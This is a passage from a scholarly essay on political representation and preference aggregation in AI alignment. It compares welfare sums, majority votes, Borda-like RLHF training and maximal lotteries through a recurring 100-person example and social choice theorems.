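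A claim to represent people can also silence them, because officials who believe they have already heard from the public have less reason to listen to someone who complains. But Saward points out that the same claim gives that person something to object to. If a company tells her what people like her want, she can answer that she wants something else. He calls this "reading back" and thinks no claim is immune to it.

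### Whether acceptance is enough

A self-appointed representative depends on recognition by others "in some form", according to Saward's *Liminal representation*. This leaves open who the others are. The audience may be the group that the claim is about, but *Normative Perspectives on Audience-Based Evaluation of Representation*, by Wilker, notes that it may also be the whole constituency or the political decision-makers. If officials are a sufficient audience, a company could represent the public by convincing a few of them before anyone else had heard of it. Saward also gives the example of a teacher who thinks of himself as representing his students and is the only audience for that claim. A company whose staff sincerely believed they spoke for humanity would be making the same kind of claim.

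Even the right audience may accept a claim because its maker misled them. In the 100-person example, a company that wanted to use behaviour B could tell the 15 people in group Z that B would be good for them without mentioning that C would give them 6 points instead of 1, and all 15 might accept.

Saward can reply that his theory is meant to explain representation, not to justify it. A claim can succeed without being justified, and he holds that no claim is ever fully redeemed. This is a fair defence, but it means the theory can describe how a company came to be treated as the voice of the public without showing whether the company deserves to be.

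Constructivists, who think that representing people helps to form their identities and interests, also have a more ambitious reply, which is that if all politics shapes what people want, there is no public will independent of politics to compare a claim with. The political theorist Lisa Disch, whose work Fossen discusses, would instead judge a political system by how far it encourages the represented to object and takes their objections into account. A company would not do well by this standard merely because nobody contradicted it.

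Fossen finds this promising, but thinks Disch can't explain why objections should matter more than acquiescence, because she rejects Pitkin's idea that the represented come first. He reads that idea as a point about justification. Representatives owe the people they represent reasons that refer to those people's interests, and the people owe them no such reasons. A representative who influences what people want still owes them those reasons. Objections matter because the representative may have misjudged people's interests. On this reading, a company that responds to criticism only by trying to make its objective more popular isn't acting for the public, even if it succeeds.

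Montanaro (2017) deals more directly with the problem of the wrong audience. She studies self-appointed representatives such as Oxfam, which presses governments for fair trade rules on behalf of the world's poor although nobody elected it. She thinks such organizations can represent people democratically but do not always do so. Her account separates the affected constituency, whose interests are at stake, from the authorizing constituency, whose support gives the representative its influence. For a charity, the first may be poor farmers and the second rich donors. Self-appointed representation is democratic if it gives the affected people a political presence and lets them authorize the representative and hold it to account. They might do this without elections, by joining, protesting or withdrawing their support.

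OpenAI's project meets these conditions only in part. It gave about 1,000 people a hearing on questions that companies usually settle alone. But OpenAI's influence comes largely from customers, investors and officials, and its models affect many people who are none of these. The participants also could not stop a change to the Spec by withdrawing their support. Montanaro's conditions bring authorization and accountability back into the theory, because acceptance counts for little unless it comes from the people affected and they can withdraw it.

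### Where the four tests apply

The answers lead to different questions under each test.

| Test | If only the developer can represent people | If an objective can portray people | If an audience's acceptance matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorization | Did people authorize the developer? | A portrait does not need it | Did the people affected accept the claim? |
| Accountability | Can people question and remove the developer? | A portrait does not need it, though people may dispute it | Can they withdraw their acceptance? |
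| Likeness | Does the developer know what people are like? | Does the objective match the people it describes? | Does the picture in the claim match them, and did the claim change them? |
| Acting for | Does the developer serve people and respond to them? | A portrait does not act | Does the arrangement serve people and respond to objections? |

If only the developer can represent people, all four tests apply to the company, and an accurate objective is merely evidence that the company understands its mandate. If an objective can represent people as a portrait or a symbol does, one can test the objective itself, but only for likeness in the first case and acceptance in the second. Under a theory based on audiences, one has to examine together the company, the survey, the objective and whoever accepted the claim.

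These answers conflict less than they seem to, because an objective can portray a public that its developer has no standing to act for. But a developer needs different evidence for claiming to portray people and for claiming to act for them. A survey that finds 80 percent agreement is evidence about how well the objective portrays the public, and it would be equally good evidence if a university had run it with no intention of acting for anyone.

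An aggregation rule can't be authorized or dismissed as a developer can, but people can authorize a developer to use it and demand that the developer stop. The rule still affects how well the developer does on the other tests, because it determines which features of people's preferences the objective keeps, which options it selects, and what reasons the developer can give to someone who loses.

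## Which tests a welfare sum can pass

A developer that picks the behaviour with the highest total benefit can tell anyone who loses out that it counted their benefit as much as everyone else's. A welfare sum is therefore more likely to pass the test of acting for people than any of the other tests.

### Harsanyi's argument for adding up

A developer could count everyone equally without adding up their benefits, for example by multiplying them or by giving extra weight to those who have least. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (2025) that John Stuart Mill, Henry Sidgwick and Richard Hare all argued for utilitarianism but took the adding up for granted. By the middle of the twentieth century, many economists thought the sum naive. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), the economist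 John Harsanyi describes how critics had proposed replacing it with a function whose form depends on one's own values. He thought a few modest conditions would be enough to justify the sum.

His argument uses gambles to put numbers on benefits. A person's best outcome gets 10 points and her worst gets 0. If she would do just as well with a third outcome as with a 70 percent chance of the best and a 30 percent chance of the worst, the third outcome gets 7. Economists call these numbers von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities. The value of any gamble to her is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities.

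The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out the conditions of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem:

1. For each person, the ranking of gambles from better to worse obeys the axioms of expected utility theory, so numbers of this kind exist.
2. The overall ranking, which says what is better for the group, obeys the same axioms.
3. If one gamble is at least as good as another for everybody, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for somebody, it is better overall.

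By the third condition, two gambles that are equally good for each person are equally good overall, so the overall value can depend only on the individual values. By the other two, a coin toss between two options has a value halfway between theirs, both for each person and overall. Only a weighted sum of the individual values behaves like this:

W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

Multiplying people's points fails the second condition because it can rank a coin toss between two equally good options above both of them. Suppose one option gives two people 10 and 0 points, and another gives them 0 and 10. Both products are 0. But a coin toss between the options gives each person an expected 5 points, and the product of those is 25. Some critics, including the economist Peter Diamond, think the coin toss really is better because it gives both people a chance, so they would reject the second condition.

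The theorem also doesn't determine the weights. A person's choices among gambles can't show whether her 10 is as large a benefit as someone else's 10, so equal weights need a separate argument. In the 100-person example, if each point to group Z counted three times as much as a point to anyone else, behaviour C would beat B by 695 to 675.

Amartya Sen and John Weymark object that Harsanyi has shown only that overall good is a sum of von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, which may differ from well-being. Someone who hates risk might prefer a middling outcome to a fairly good gamble. Her preference would give that outcome a high score, even if her life would go only moderately well in it. Greaves replies that words like "well-being" had no exact scale before decision theory, so there was no independent quantity that Harsanyi failed to measure. This is a reasonable defence of Harsanyi, but a developer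 would still have to choose between a satisfaction survey and a series of gambles, which could produce different totals.

### Whether serving the total serves each person

The sum picks behaviour B in the 100-person example, which leaves the 15 people in group Z with 1 point out of 10. John Rawls's objection to utilitarianism in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) applies here. One person can sensibly accept a painful operation for better health later, because she gets both the pain and the health. Utilitarians extend this reasoning to a whole society, where one person may suffer the harm while another gets the benefit. Rawls thinks this ignores the separateness of persons. The large total under B doesn't compensate anyone in group Z, because nobody experiences the total.

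A utilitarian can answer that the other options also make separate people worse off. Moving from B to C would give each member of group Z 5 more points, or 75 altogether, but it would take 5 points from each of the 30 people in group Y and 1 from each of the 55 in group X, or 205 altogether. If the separateness of persons is a reason to care about someone in group Z who loses 5 points, it is equally a reason to care about someone in group Y who loses 5, and group Y has twice as many people.

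Critics can reply that the people in group Y would still have 5 points under C, while those in group Z have only 1 under B. Prioritarians give more weight to benefits for the worse off by transforming each person's benefit before adding. Mild transformations don't change the result. Adding square roots, for example, still puts B first, with 245 against 227 for C. A stronger version, which minimizes the sum of 1/uᵢ, picks C. But if the numbers are von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, any such transformation violates at least one of Harsanyi's conditions.

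Utilitarians have another reply when a rule governs many decisions. Suppose a chatbot faces 100 choices like this one, with people randomly reassigned to the three groups each time. Always choosing the option like B would give people an average of 130 more points each than always choosing the option like C, and almost nobody would end up worse off. Everyone would then have a self-interested reason to want the chatbot to use the sum. But if the same 15 people were in group Z every time, each of them would lose 500 points.

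Acting for a group's total welfare can therefore count as acting for each member, depending partly on whether the same people keep losing. Pitkin requires that people receive reasons that refer to their interests and that their representative not persistently conflict with their wishes. A welfare sum can meet both conditions if the losers change from one decision to the next. But if a minority, such as people who speak a language the chatbot handles badly, always loses, the only reason they can be given may be that others gained more. A negotiator who won big raises for most of the nurses by giving up the pensions of a few might have done well by the nursing staff as a whole, but those few could fairly say that she had not acted for them.

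### Why comparisons do not reveal the sum

All of this assumes that the developer knows how large the benefits are, but it usually knows only which response each annotator preferred. The table below keeps every group's ranking from the original example and changes only the size of the benefits.

| | People | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group X | 55 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Group Y | 30 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
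| Group Z | 15 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Total benefit | 100 | 610 | 160 | 105 |

The sum is now much larger for A. If people always choose the response that benefits them more, they would answer every comparison just as they did when the sum was larger for B. A developer with only those answers can't tell which situation it is in, however many people it asks. If it assumes the original benefits and chooses B, it may get 160 points when A would have given 610.

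Real annotators are less consistent. They are more likely to choose the better response when the difference is large, so how often they choose it carries some information about strength of preference. If the chance of choosing a response rose linearly with its advantage, this information would be enough to find the response with the highest total welfare. Halpern and colleagues report that for any other relationship, comparisons alone cannot reliably identify that response, even when there are only two to choose from.

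Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the probability of choosing an option levels off as its advantage grows. With the version used earlier, someone who gains 1 point more from y than from z chooses y 73 percent of the time. An advantage of 5 points raises this to 99.3 percent, and 10 points to 99.995 percent. The last 5 points have almost no effect on her choices, but they count as much as any other 5 points in the sum.

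Suppose that 31.6 percent of a large population gain 10 points more from y, while the other 68.4 percent gain 1 point more from z. Then y wins half of the comparisons, although it is better by about 2.5 points per person on average. Now swap the two responses, so that the minority strongly prefers z. Again y wins half of the comparisons, but now z is better by the same amount. If each annotator judges only one pair, the data from the two populations look identical. (With straight-line responses, running from 50 percent at no advantage to 100 percent at 10 points, y would have won 62 percent in the first population and 38 percent in the second.)

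### How much benefit a rule can lose

A rule that can't find the best response may still find one that is nearly as good. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the shortfall by a rule's distortion, which compares the highest average benefit available with the average benefit the rule achieves:

distortion = worst case of (best achievable average benefit ÷ average benefit achieved)

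The worst case covers every possible population, and the researchers assume unlimited comparisons. A rule with a distortion of 1 always does as well as possible, while a rule with a distortion of 5 achieves only a fifth of the available welfare in some population.

The results depend on how sharply people's choices follow their benefits. Call this sharpness η, and put benefits on a scale from 0 to 1:

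P(y over z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−η(u(y) − u(z))))

When η is near zero, people choose almost at random. When it is large, they nearly always choose the option that is better for them, even if it is only slightly better. The table's bounds for standard reward learning apply when the developer doesn't have to keep the language model close to its starting version.

| η | Chance of choosing the better response, gap of 0.1 | Same, gap of 1 | Distortion no rule can guarantee to beat, with one comparison per person | Most that standard reward learning can have |
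|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 62% | 99% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 73% | over 99.9% | 5.0 | 25 |

If each annotator gives one comparison and η is large, every rule has a distortion of at least about η/2. Standard reward learning has a distortion between about η and the order of η², so it can guarantee at most about half the share of the available benefit that the best rule can. Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a model to win at least half the time in head-to-head comparisons with any alternative, reaches the minimum distortion.

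More decisive annotators make the problem worse, because people who always choose what is better for them reveal only how they rank the options. If they sometimes made mistakes, their choices would also give some information about how close the options are.

Gölz and colleagues prove the minimum with an example in which comparisons don't reveal the best response. With η = 10 and the same 10-point scale, about 5 percent of people get 10 points from response a and nothing from any other. Everyone else gets a tenth of a point from each of the other responses and nothing from a. With the right proportions, every response wins half of its comparisons against every other. On average, a provides five times as much benefit as any other response, but no rule can identify it from these comparisons except by luck.

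The losses can be far greater when the developer keeps the trained model close to its starting version, as is usual. For standard reward learning, distortion can then grow exponentially with η. In one example from the same paper, almost every comparison involves a response c that the starting model hardly ever produces, so the scores of a and b depend mostly on how often each beats c. Most people get a small benefit from a and none from b, but a tiny minority likes b so much that b beats c slightly more often than a does and gets the higher score. The trained model has to stay too close to the starting model to produce c, so it produces b instead of a, and nearly all the available benefit is lost.

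Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026), in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, trace this exponential loss to the mismatch between the responses people compare and those the starting model produces. They analyse a version of the method that limits extreme scores. Without a mismatch, it reaches a distortion of order η, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. They describe the loss as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. A developer can therefore avoid the worst results by collecting comparisons of responses that its model would give, but it still can't recover the total exactly. These are worst-case bounds, so they don't show how much benefit existing chatbots lose.

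### What richer questions recover

One remedy is to ask people how much they would benefit, but people who know that a higher number counts for more have a reason to exaggerate. In the original example, the members of group X could report 10 points for A and 0 for the others. A, their favourite, would then win with 640 points to B's 315.

Asking each person for more comparisons works better in theory. Gölz and colleagues note that if one person judged the same pairs many times, with independent errors, her choices would reveal her benefits up to a constant. Few annotators would put up with this. Halpern and colleagues describe research in which two comparisons per annotator are enough to identify the mix of preference types in a population, under mild assumptions about how those types are structured. Other work gets nearly complete information by asking people to pick the best of three responses,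 again under structural assumptions.

These methods recover more than the sum. Suppose one response gives everybody 2 points, and another gives half the people 3 and the rest 1. The totals are equal, but a developer can't tell from a single comparison per person which response a more egalitarian rule would select. Once the developer knows the mix of preferences, it can apply any rule, but it has to choose one that uses the extra information. Gölz and colleagues show that asking more questions doesn't remove the η/2 limit for rules that rarely select a response that loses to every other one. Such a response can have the highest total if a minority likes it enough.

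A developer could also record how long people take to answer. *Time will tell* (2018) proposed response times as a new way to measure the strength of preference that utilitarianism needs. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to language models. It uses the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which a person gathers noisy evidence about two options until the evidence reaches a threshold in favour of one. The evidence builds up faster when the difference in benefit between the options is greater.

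Response times can show how strongly someone prefers an option when her choices don't. Under the model, raising an option's advantage for her from 5 to 10 points barely changes her choices but roughly halves her average response time. In the population where 31.6 percent strongly prefer y, most of the quick answers would favour y, although half of all answers favour z.

The estimate of the average difference in benefit is:

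(1/n) × ( z₁w(t₁) + z₂w(t₂) + … + zₙw(tₙ) )

Here zᵢ is 1 if person i chose the first response and −1 if she chose the second, tᵢ is her response time, and w is a weight that depends on the threshold. If the threshold is known, the estimate is correct on average for any mix of preferences. If the threshold is unknown, Echenique and colleagues estimate it from the response times, mainly the fastest ones. Their method needs only one choice from each person and no record of who made it. On simulated data and on an existing dataset of choices between rewards at different times, it did about as well as a method that knew the threshold. The method that used choices alone stopped improving while its error was still substantial.

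The method assumes that everyone has the same threshold, and therefore that people's strengths of preference are comparable. A cautious annotator with a high threshold would take longer than an impulsive one who cared just as much. Slow reading causes a similar problem, and Echenique and colleagues discuss adjustments for both. Without these adjustments, a developer could underestimate the preferences of people working in a second language. The test data did not include judgments of chatbot responses, and standard preference datasets don't yet record response times. The result is promising for estimating a total, but it doesn't settle whether one person's points should count the same as another's.

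### Likeness to a person who does not exist

Even a perfectly measured sum does poorly on likeness. Behaviour B gives an average of 6.45 points, but nobody in the example gets 6.45. The total can be the same whether everybody does moderately well or some do very well and others badly, so it can't show how people's interests differ. B also does poorly on output likeness, because it is the first choice of only 30 of the 100 people.

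Gölz and colleagues say the standard reward model describes a "mythical user", the single person whose preferences would best explain everyone's answers. This user doesn't reliably represent even the average person, because the model can rank one response above another that benefits people more on average.

### A total that people cannot check

People can hold a developer accountable only if they can dispute its account of what it did. A majority count is easy to dispute because anyone with the ballots can recount them. But if a developer announces that B has the highest total benefit, the answers it collected may not show whether this is true.

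In the 100-person example, the rankings are consistent with any of the three behaviours having the highest total. The original benefits favour B, and the second set favours A. A third set favours C, with 420 points against 355 for B and 125 for A:

| | People | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group X | 55 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Group Y | 30 | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| Group Z | 15 | 1 | 0 | 10 |

So a developer that prefers one behaviour for commercial reasons can choose benefit numbers that support it without contradicting anything the public said. A member of group Z could object that B does little for her, but the developer could agree and say that others gain more. To refute this, she would need to know how much thousands of strangers benefit, and the developer may be the only one with an estimate.

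Publishing the comparisons would be of limited help, because an outsider who repeated the calculation would have to make the same assumptions about strength of preference. The developer would also need to publish those assumptions and show whether the winner changes under other plausible ones. If B won under nearly all of them, critics would have little to object to. If the result depended on one disputed weight, people would at least know what to argue about. They could then contest the sum more easily, but they would still have no power to replace the objective.

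### Harsanyi's impartial chooser

Harsanyi's Impartial Observer Theorem may seem to supply the missing authorization. He imagines someone choosing a state of society without knowing who she will be, with an equal chance of being each member. If she follows expected utility theory, she will choose the state with the highest average benefit, which in the example is B. Since anyone in her position would choose the same, one might conclude that everyone has agreed to the sum.

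But Harsanyi uses this imagined chooser to work out which outcome is better. According to Greaves, he thinks the moral point of view gives equal, positive weight to each person's interests, and that the chooser's preferences show what is best from that point of view. The argument would be just as good or bad if no real person had ever heard of it. The chooser also doesn't bargain with anybody, because she is the only one choosing.

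Rawls used a similar device, but the people behind his veil of ignorance protect themselves against the worst position, so they would choose C in this example. He and Harsanyi disagree about how to choose rationally under uncertainty, and no signature or vote could settle that disagreement.

The impartial chooser therefore gives a reason to use the sum but, like other forms of hypothetical consent, does not authorize its use. The reason may still be worth giving to group Z, whose members might accept that they would have chosen B if they had not known which group they were in.

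Real people could authorize a welfare sum by voting for it, but voting for an instruction to maximize total benefit wouldn't be enough. That instruction doesn't specify whether benefit means satisfaction, health or preferences among gambles, or how to compare one person's benefit with another's. Whoever fills in these details may determine which behaviour has the highest total. If voters left the details to the developer, they would be authorizing the developer to choose A, B or C and present that choice as the result of the sum.

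## Which tests a majority vote can pass

A developer has to assume much less to use a majority vote than to use a welfare sum. In the 100-person example, behaviour A beats B by 70 to 30 and C by 55 to 45, whatever anyone assumes about the size of the benefits. If the 100 people have agreed to vote, each can also see that their ballot counts as much as anyone else's. Of the three tests, a majority vote is therefore most likely to pass authorization.

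### May's theorem

When there are only two options, majority rule is the only rule that meets a short list of conditions, as May (1952) proved in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*. Hansen (2009), whose slides on the theorem share May's title, writes each person's vote as 1 for option x, −1 for option y and 0 for indifference. A decision rule turns the list of votes into a group result, which is also 1, −1 or 0. The conditions are:

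1. Decisiveness: every possible list of votes gives exactly one result.
2. Anonymity: if two people swap votes, the result stays the same.
3. Neutrality: if everyone reverses their vote, the result reverses.
4. Positive responsiveness: if the result is x or a tie, and then somebody moves towards x while nobody moves away from it, the result is x.

The proof starts from anonymity, which means that only the number of votes for each option matters. If x and y have equal numbers of votes, reversing every vote leaves those numbers unchanged, so the result must stay the same. But neutrality requires the result to reverse, so it must be a tie. Positive responsiveness then means that one more vote for x makes x win, and that further votes for x can't change this.

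The conditions rule out some arrangements that a company might like. Extra votes for shareholders violate anonymity. Requiring a two-thirds majority to change the company's existing rules violates neutrality, because it favours those rules.

The theorem supports majority rule as a way to settle a disagreement when people can't agree on how strong each person's preference is. It doesn't refute the welfare sum, because May's set-up records only which option people prefer, not how much. The losers of a vote don't have to accept that they were wrong or that their interests matter less. Coyne calls majority rule the default way of settling disagreements, and notes that many people think it gives even the losers a reason to comply.

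In 1962 the philosopher Richard Wollheim argued that a democrat who votes for one option and sees another win seems, paradoxically, to believe both that her choice should be implemented and that the winner should be. One answer is that she has a view about which option is better and another about who gets to decide. Authorization needs only the second view, so Group Y could go on detesting behaviour A and still accept that the company may adopt it.

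### What the annotators voted on

May's theorem takes the voters and the two options as given. In an election, citizens usually know what the options are and that the winner will take office. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) compares elections with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In both, people state preferences that then determine what happens to everyone, but the paper also finds key differences that affect how familiar results about voting carry over to RLHF.

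An annotator who prefers one answer about headaches to another has voted, at most, on those two answers. She hasn't voted on who else should be an annotator, how the developer should combine their choices, or whether the resulting objective should govern a chatbot that millions of people use. Counting ballots normally requires no extrapolation, but Halpern and colleagues point out that a reward model has to extrapolate from the responses people judged to other responses, from the selected prompts to other prompts, and from the annotators to a wider population.

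Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a company that builds a chatbot to advise students on applying to college. The company asks customers whether they would rather see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, or something else. Most customers are well off and choose something else, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less often. These customers may be answering honestly about what is useful to them, but the company never asks them whether the chatbot should stop telling poorer students how to pay for college, and many might say no.

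Coyne suggests asking annotators whether the system should be able to produce an output, because this wording tells them how their answers will be used. A developer who asked this would come closer to holding a vote, although the annotators would still be voting on one output at a time.

### What training computes

Even if a developer treats every comparison as a vote, the standard reward model doesn't count those votes by majority. Under the idealized conditions described earlier, Bradley-Terry fitting ranks responses by Borda score. Siththaranjan and colleagues state this for RLHF as an equivalence:

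r(y) > r(z) if and only if Borda(y) > Borda(z)

In the 100-person example, one can calculate a behaviour's Borda score by adding up the votes it receives in its two contests. A gets 70 + 55 = 125, B gets 30 + 85 = 115, and C gets 45 + 15 = 60. (Dividing by 200 gives the proportions used earlier.)

The proof looks at the point where the fit is as good as possible, so that a small change to any one score no longer improves it. At that point, the share of contests that the model predicts y will win, averaged over its opponents z, equals the share that y actually wins:

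Borda(y) = average over z of 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(z))))

The right-hand side rises whenever r(y) rises. A response with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher fitted score.

The model only has to get these averages right. If each pair of behaviours appears equally often, the best-fitting scores put A 0.14 points above B, and B 0.78 points above C. These scores give the following predictions:

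| Contest | Actual share preferring the first | Share the model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 70% | 53.5% |
| A against C | 55% | 71.5% |
| B against C | 85% | 68.5% |

A's average is 62.5 percent in both columns, and B's and C's averages also match, but the model gets every individual contest wrong.

Here the Borda winner is also the majority winner, but that depends on how people rank the options. Suppose six of the 15 people in group Z came to prefer B to A. A would still be the first choice of 55 people and would still beat B by 64 to 36. But B would have the higher Borda score, by 121 to 119, because only nine people would rank B last, while 36 would rank A last. According to Halpern and colleagues, the Borda rule favours broadly acceptable responses, and its critics complain that this can reward blandness. B may well be a better compromise than A, but if the 100 people had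 authorized a majority vote, a developer that trained its chatbot towards B wouldn't be carrying out their decision.

Annotators who understood this could also change the result by lying. If three people in group X pretended to prefer C to B, B's score would fall to 118 and A would win again. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn of this incentive, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists it among the expected failures of Borda-like training, along with averaging that dilutes a large group's preferences. In a majority vote between two options, by contrast, nobody can gain by voting for the one they like less.

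A developer can get closer to majority rule by keeping only the majority's choice in each comparison, which yields the Copeland rule. A wins both of its comparisons whether or not the six people in group Z change their minds, so it stays first. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports a related result by Xiao and colleagues, who found that RLHF respects pairwise majorities if a single person labels each comparison. But that person's choice then counts as the majority's, even if most of the population disagrees.

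Real reward models can also fail in a way that neither rule would. The same parameters determine all of a model's scores, so it can't score each response independently. Ge and colleagues proved that if the scores are a linear function of fixed features, fitting the model can reverse a unanimous preference. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes their example with six options, in which every voter prefers one option to another but the fitted model ranks them the other way round. The model could have produced a ranking that agreed with the majority on every pair. Halpern and colleagues explain that fitting finds the best compromise among all the comparisons, and may get a unanimous one wrong if it has little effect on the total error. The proof doesn't establish how common such failures are.

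### When every option loses to another

May's theorem applies only to choices between two options. With three, majority preferences can form a Condorcet cycle, and moving a few people between groups in the 100-person example would produce one. Suppose five people from group X had belonged to group Y and another five to group Z, so that the groups had 45, 35 and 20 members. A would then beat B by 65 to 35, B would beat C by 80 to 20, and C would beat A by 55 to 45. Each person's ranking is consistent, but whichever behaviour the developer adopts, a majority would prefer one of the others.

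Whoever sets the order of voting can then decide the outcome. If people vote on A against B and then on the winner against C, C wins. If they start with B against C, A wins, and if they start with C against A, B wins. A developer could hold any of these votes honestly and announce that the public had chosen the result.

The Copeland rule can't break this deadlock because each behaviour wins one contest. The Borda rule does pick a winner, B, with 115 points against 110 for A and 75 for C, although 65 of the 100 people prefer A to B. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) proposes randomizing instead. The best-known way to do so is a maximal lottery. Let M(a, b) be the number of people who prefer a to b minus the number who prefer b to a. A maximal lottery p assigns a probability to each option so that, for any rival lottery q:

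sum over all a and b of p(a) × M(a, b) × q(b) ≥ 0

If we repeatedly draw one option from the maximal lottery and one from a rival lottery, and people vote between the two, the rival can't get more votes on average. In the cycle, the maximal lottery picks A 60 percent of the time, B 10 percent and C 30 percent. Against a rival that always picks B, it wins by 30 votes when it draws A and loses by 60 when it draws C, so the average margin is zero. Such a lottery always exists, and if one option beats all the others, as A does in the original example, that option gets all the probability.

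Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, show that Nash learning from human feedback, the method with the lowest distortion, optimises for a maximal lottery. They tested a related method against standard RLHF by training a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, to name a favourite colour, using 2,048 simulated comparisons from an invented population. In one test, two-fifths of the population ranked red first, green second and blue last, and the rest ranked blue first, red second and green last. The model trained with RLHF answered red nearly every time, because red has the highest Borda score, while the model trained with the lottery method answered blue. Without green as an option, both answered blue. When the preferences formed a cycle, the RLHF model settled on one colour arbitrarily, and the lottery model gave each colour about a third of the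 time.

The experiment confirms the theory in a setting with three one-word answers and no real people. Open-ended answers are harder because, as Halpern and colleagues note, near-copies of a response can affect a maximal lottery no matter how similar they are, although exact copies don't. People would also have to authorize the lottery itself. They may accept a coin toss to decide where to eat, but be less willing to let a chatbot decide at random whether to explain a medicine's risks.

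### Winning every issue and losing the package

A developer might avoid votes on three or more options by splitting the objective into separate yes-or-no questions. Suppose five people vote separately on whether a chatbot should give political opinions, write violent fiction and discuss drug doses. Under platform P the chatbot does all three, and under platform Q it does none of them. The table shows which platform each voter agrees with on each question.

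| | Political opinions | Violent fiction | Drug doses | Platform preferred overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | Q | P | P | P |
| Voter 2 | P | Q | P | P |
| Voter 3 | P | P | Q | P |
| Voter 4 | Q | Q | Q | Q |
| Voter 5 | Q | Q | Q | Q |
| Result | Q, 3 to 2 | Q, 3 to 2 | Q, 3 to 2 | P, 3 to 2 |

If each voter cares equally about the three questions, they prefer the platform that matches their views on more of them. A majority sides with Q on every question, but three of the five voters prefer P overall. This is called Ostrogorski's paradox, after the political scientist Moisey Ostrogorsky.

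The underlying majority preferences form a Condorcet cycle. If the chatbot starts with platform P and changes its policy on one question at a time, a 3-to-2 majority supports each change. The last change produces platform Q, but a 3-to-2 majority prefers P to Q.

Most people could therefore reject a written constitution as a whole even if a developer assembled it from statements that were each popular. The paradox requires a particular pattern of votes, so it won't always occur. A developer can check for it by also asking people to vote on the finished document. If the two votes disagree, the developer has to know which one the public meant to be final, and a majority can't settle that without another vote.

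### Likeness to the majority

A majority vote does fairly well on output likeness. In the original example, always selecting A comes closer to people's first choices than always selecting B or C. When there are only two options, no fixed choice can come closer than the majority's.

With more than two options, a majority vote can choose one that is nobody's favourite. Suppose three equal groups each have a different favourite but the same second choice. That second choice beats each favourite by two to one, so it wins under majority rule. Its distance from people's first choices is 1, the worst possible.

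Keeping only the majority's answer also discards most of the information needed to describe the public, since a 51–49 split then looks the same as a 99–1 split. Coyne thinks developers should keep the percentages if they want evidence of a community's standards, whereas a simple majority verdict is a reasonable starting point if the annotators have authority to decide. So a developer that wants both to obey the public and to describe it should probably keep the original votes after counting them.

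A maximal lottery also fails the likeness test. In the cycle, it selects the three behaviours 60, 10 and 30 percent of the time, although they are the first choices of 45, 35 and 20 percent of people. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) argues that a single Borda winner can't represent a population with no majority winner, and aims instead for a system whose behaviour is proportional to the population's preferences.

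### People who keep losing

A majority vote has more trouble with acting for people. Behaviour A gives the 45 people in groups Y and Z only 2 points each. The developer can tell them that more people wanted A, but that reason is based on other people's wishes, and Pitkin requires reasons based on their own wishes or interests.

Defenders of majority rule reply that people who lose one vote will win others. Suppose 100 people vote on 100 issues, and a random 55 of them win each time. Each person can then expect to win about 55 times, and only about one in a thousand would win fewer than 40. That seems fair. But if the same 55 people vote together every time, the other 45 never win. Political theorists call a group like those 45 a persistent minority.

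An AI system's one fixed objective covers thousands of kinds of request, and someone in the minority about political opinions may be in the majority about medical advice. If disagreements about chatbots divide people differently from one kind of request to another, the defenders' reply that losers can win other votes works even though the developer trains the model only once.

Majority voting works less well if disagreements follow the same lines of income, religion or language across issues. In the Pell Grant example, the chatbot slightly improves its answers for most students but seriously harms those who can't afford college without help. Winning a vote about the chatbot's tone would hardly make up for that harm. In a parliament, a minority that cares strongly about one issue can trade its votes on another for support, but annotators judge items separately and can't bargain.

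The developer may not even know that the same people keep losing. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe an annotator's identity as hidden context, something that affects her answers but is not available to the reward model. They propose a model that predicts a range of scores for each response instead of a single score. When they combined judgments of helpfulness from some annotators with judgments of harmfulness from others, this model detected that a hidden factor was affecting the answers. A wide range can show a developer that people disagree about a response, but finding out whether the same people keep losing requires records of which annotator gave which answer.

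With such records, a developer could give minorities a share of the decisions. Suppose 60 percent of a group of friends prefer the cinema and 40 percent prefer a restaurant. If they vote every evening, they will always go to the cinema, but they could instead eat out on four evenings in ten. A developer could similarly let a minority prevail on some kinds of request, preferably those the minority cares about most. This would serve the minority better, but the developer would be overruling the majority on those requests, and the majority would have to authorize that too.

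### Whether people can vote again

Elections make officials accountable partly because they recur, but annotation usually ends when the project has enough data. If the people in the 100-person example changed their minds a year later, a chatbot trained on their old votes would continue with behaviour A.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues would like future systems to keep collecting preferences and adjusting to them, but not so abruptly that the systems become unstable or hostile users can exploit them. Regular updates would make an objective more responsive, but they would make the developer accountable only if the public could demand an update. A company that decides when and what to ask can wait until opinion moves in its favour. If majority preferences form a cycle, it can also change the result by changing what it asks, even if nobody changes their mind.

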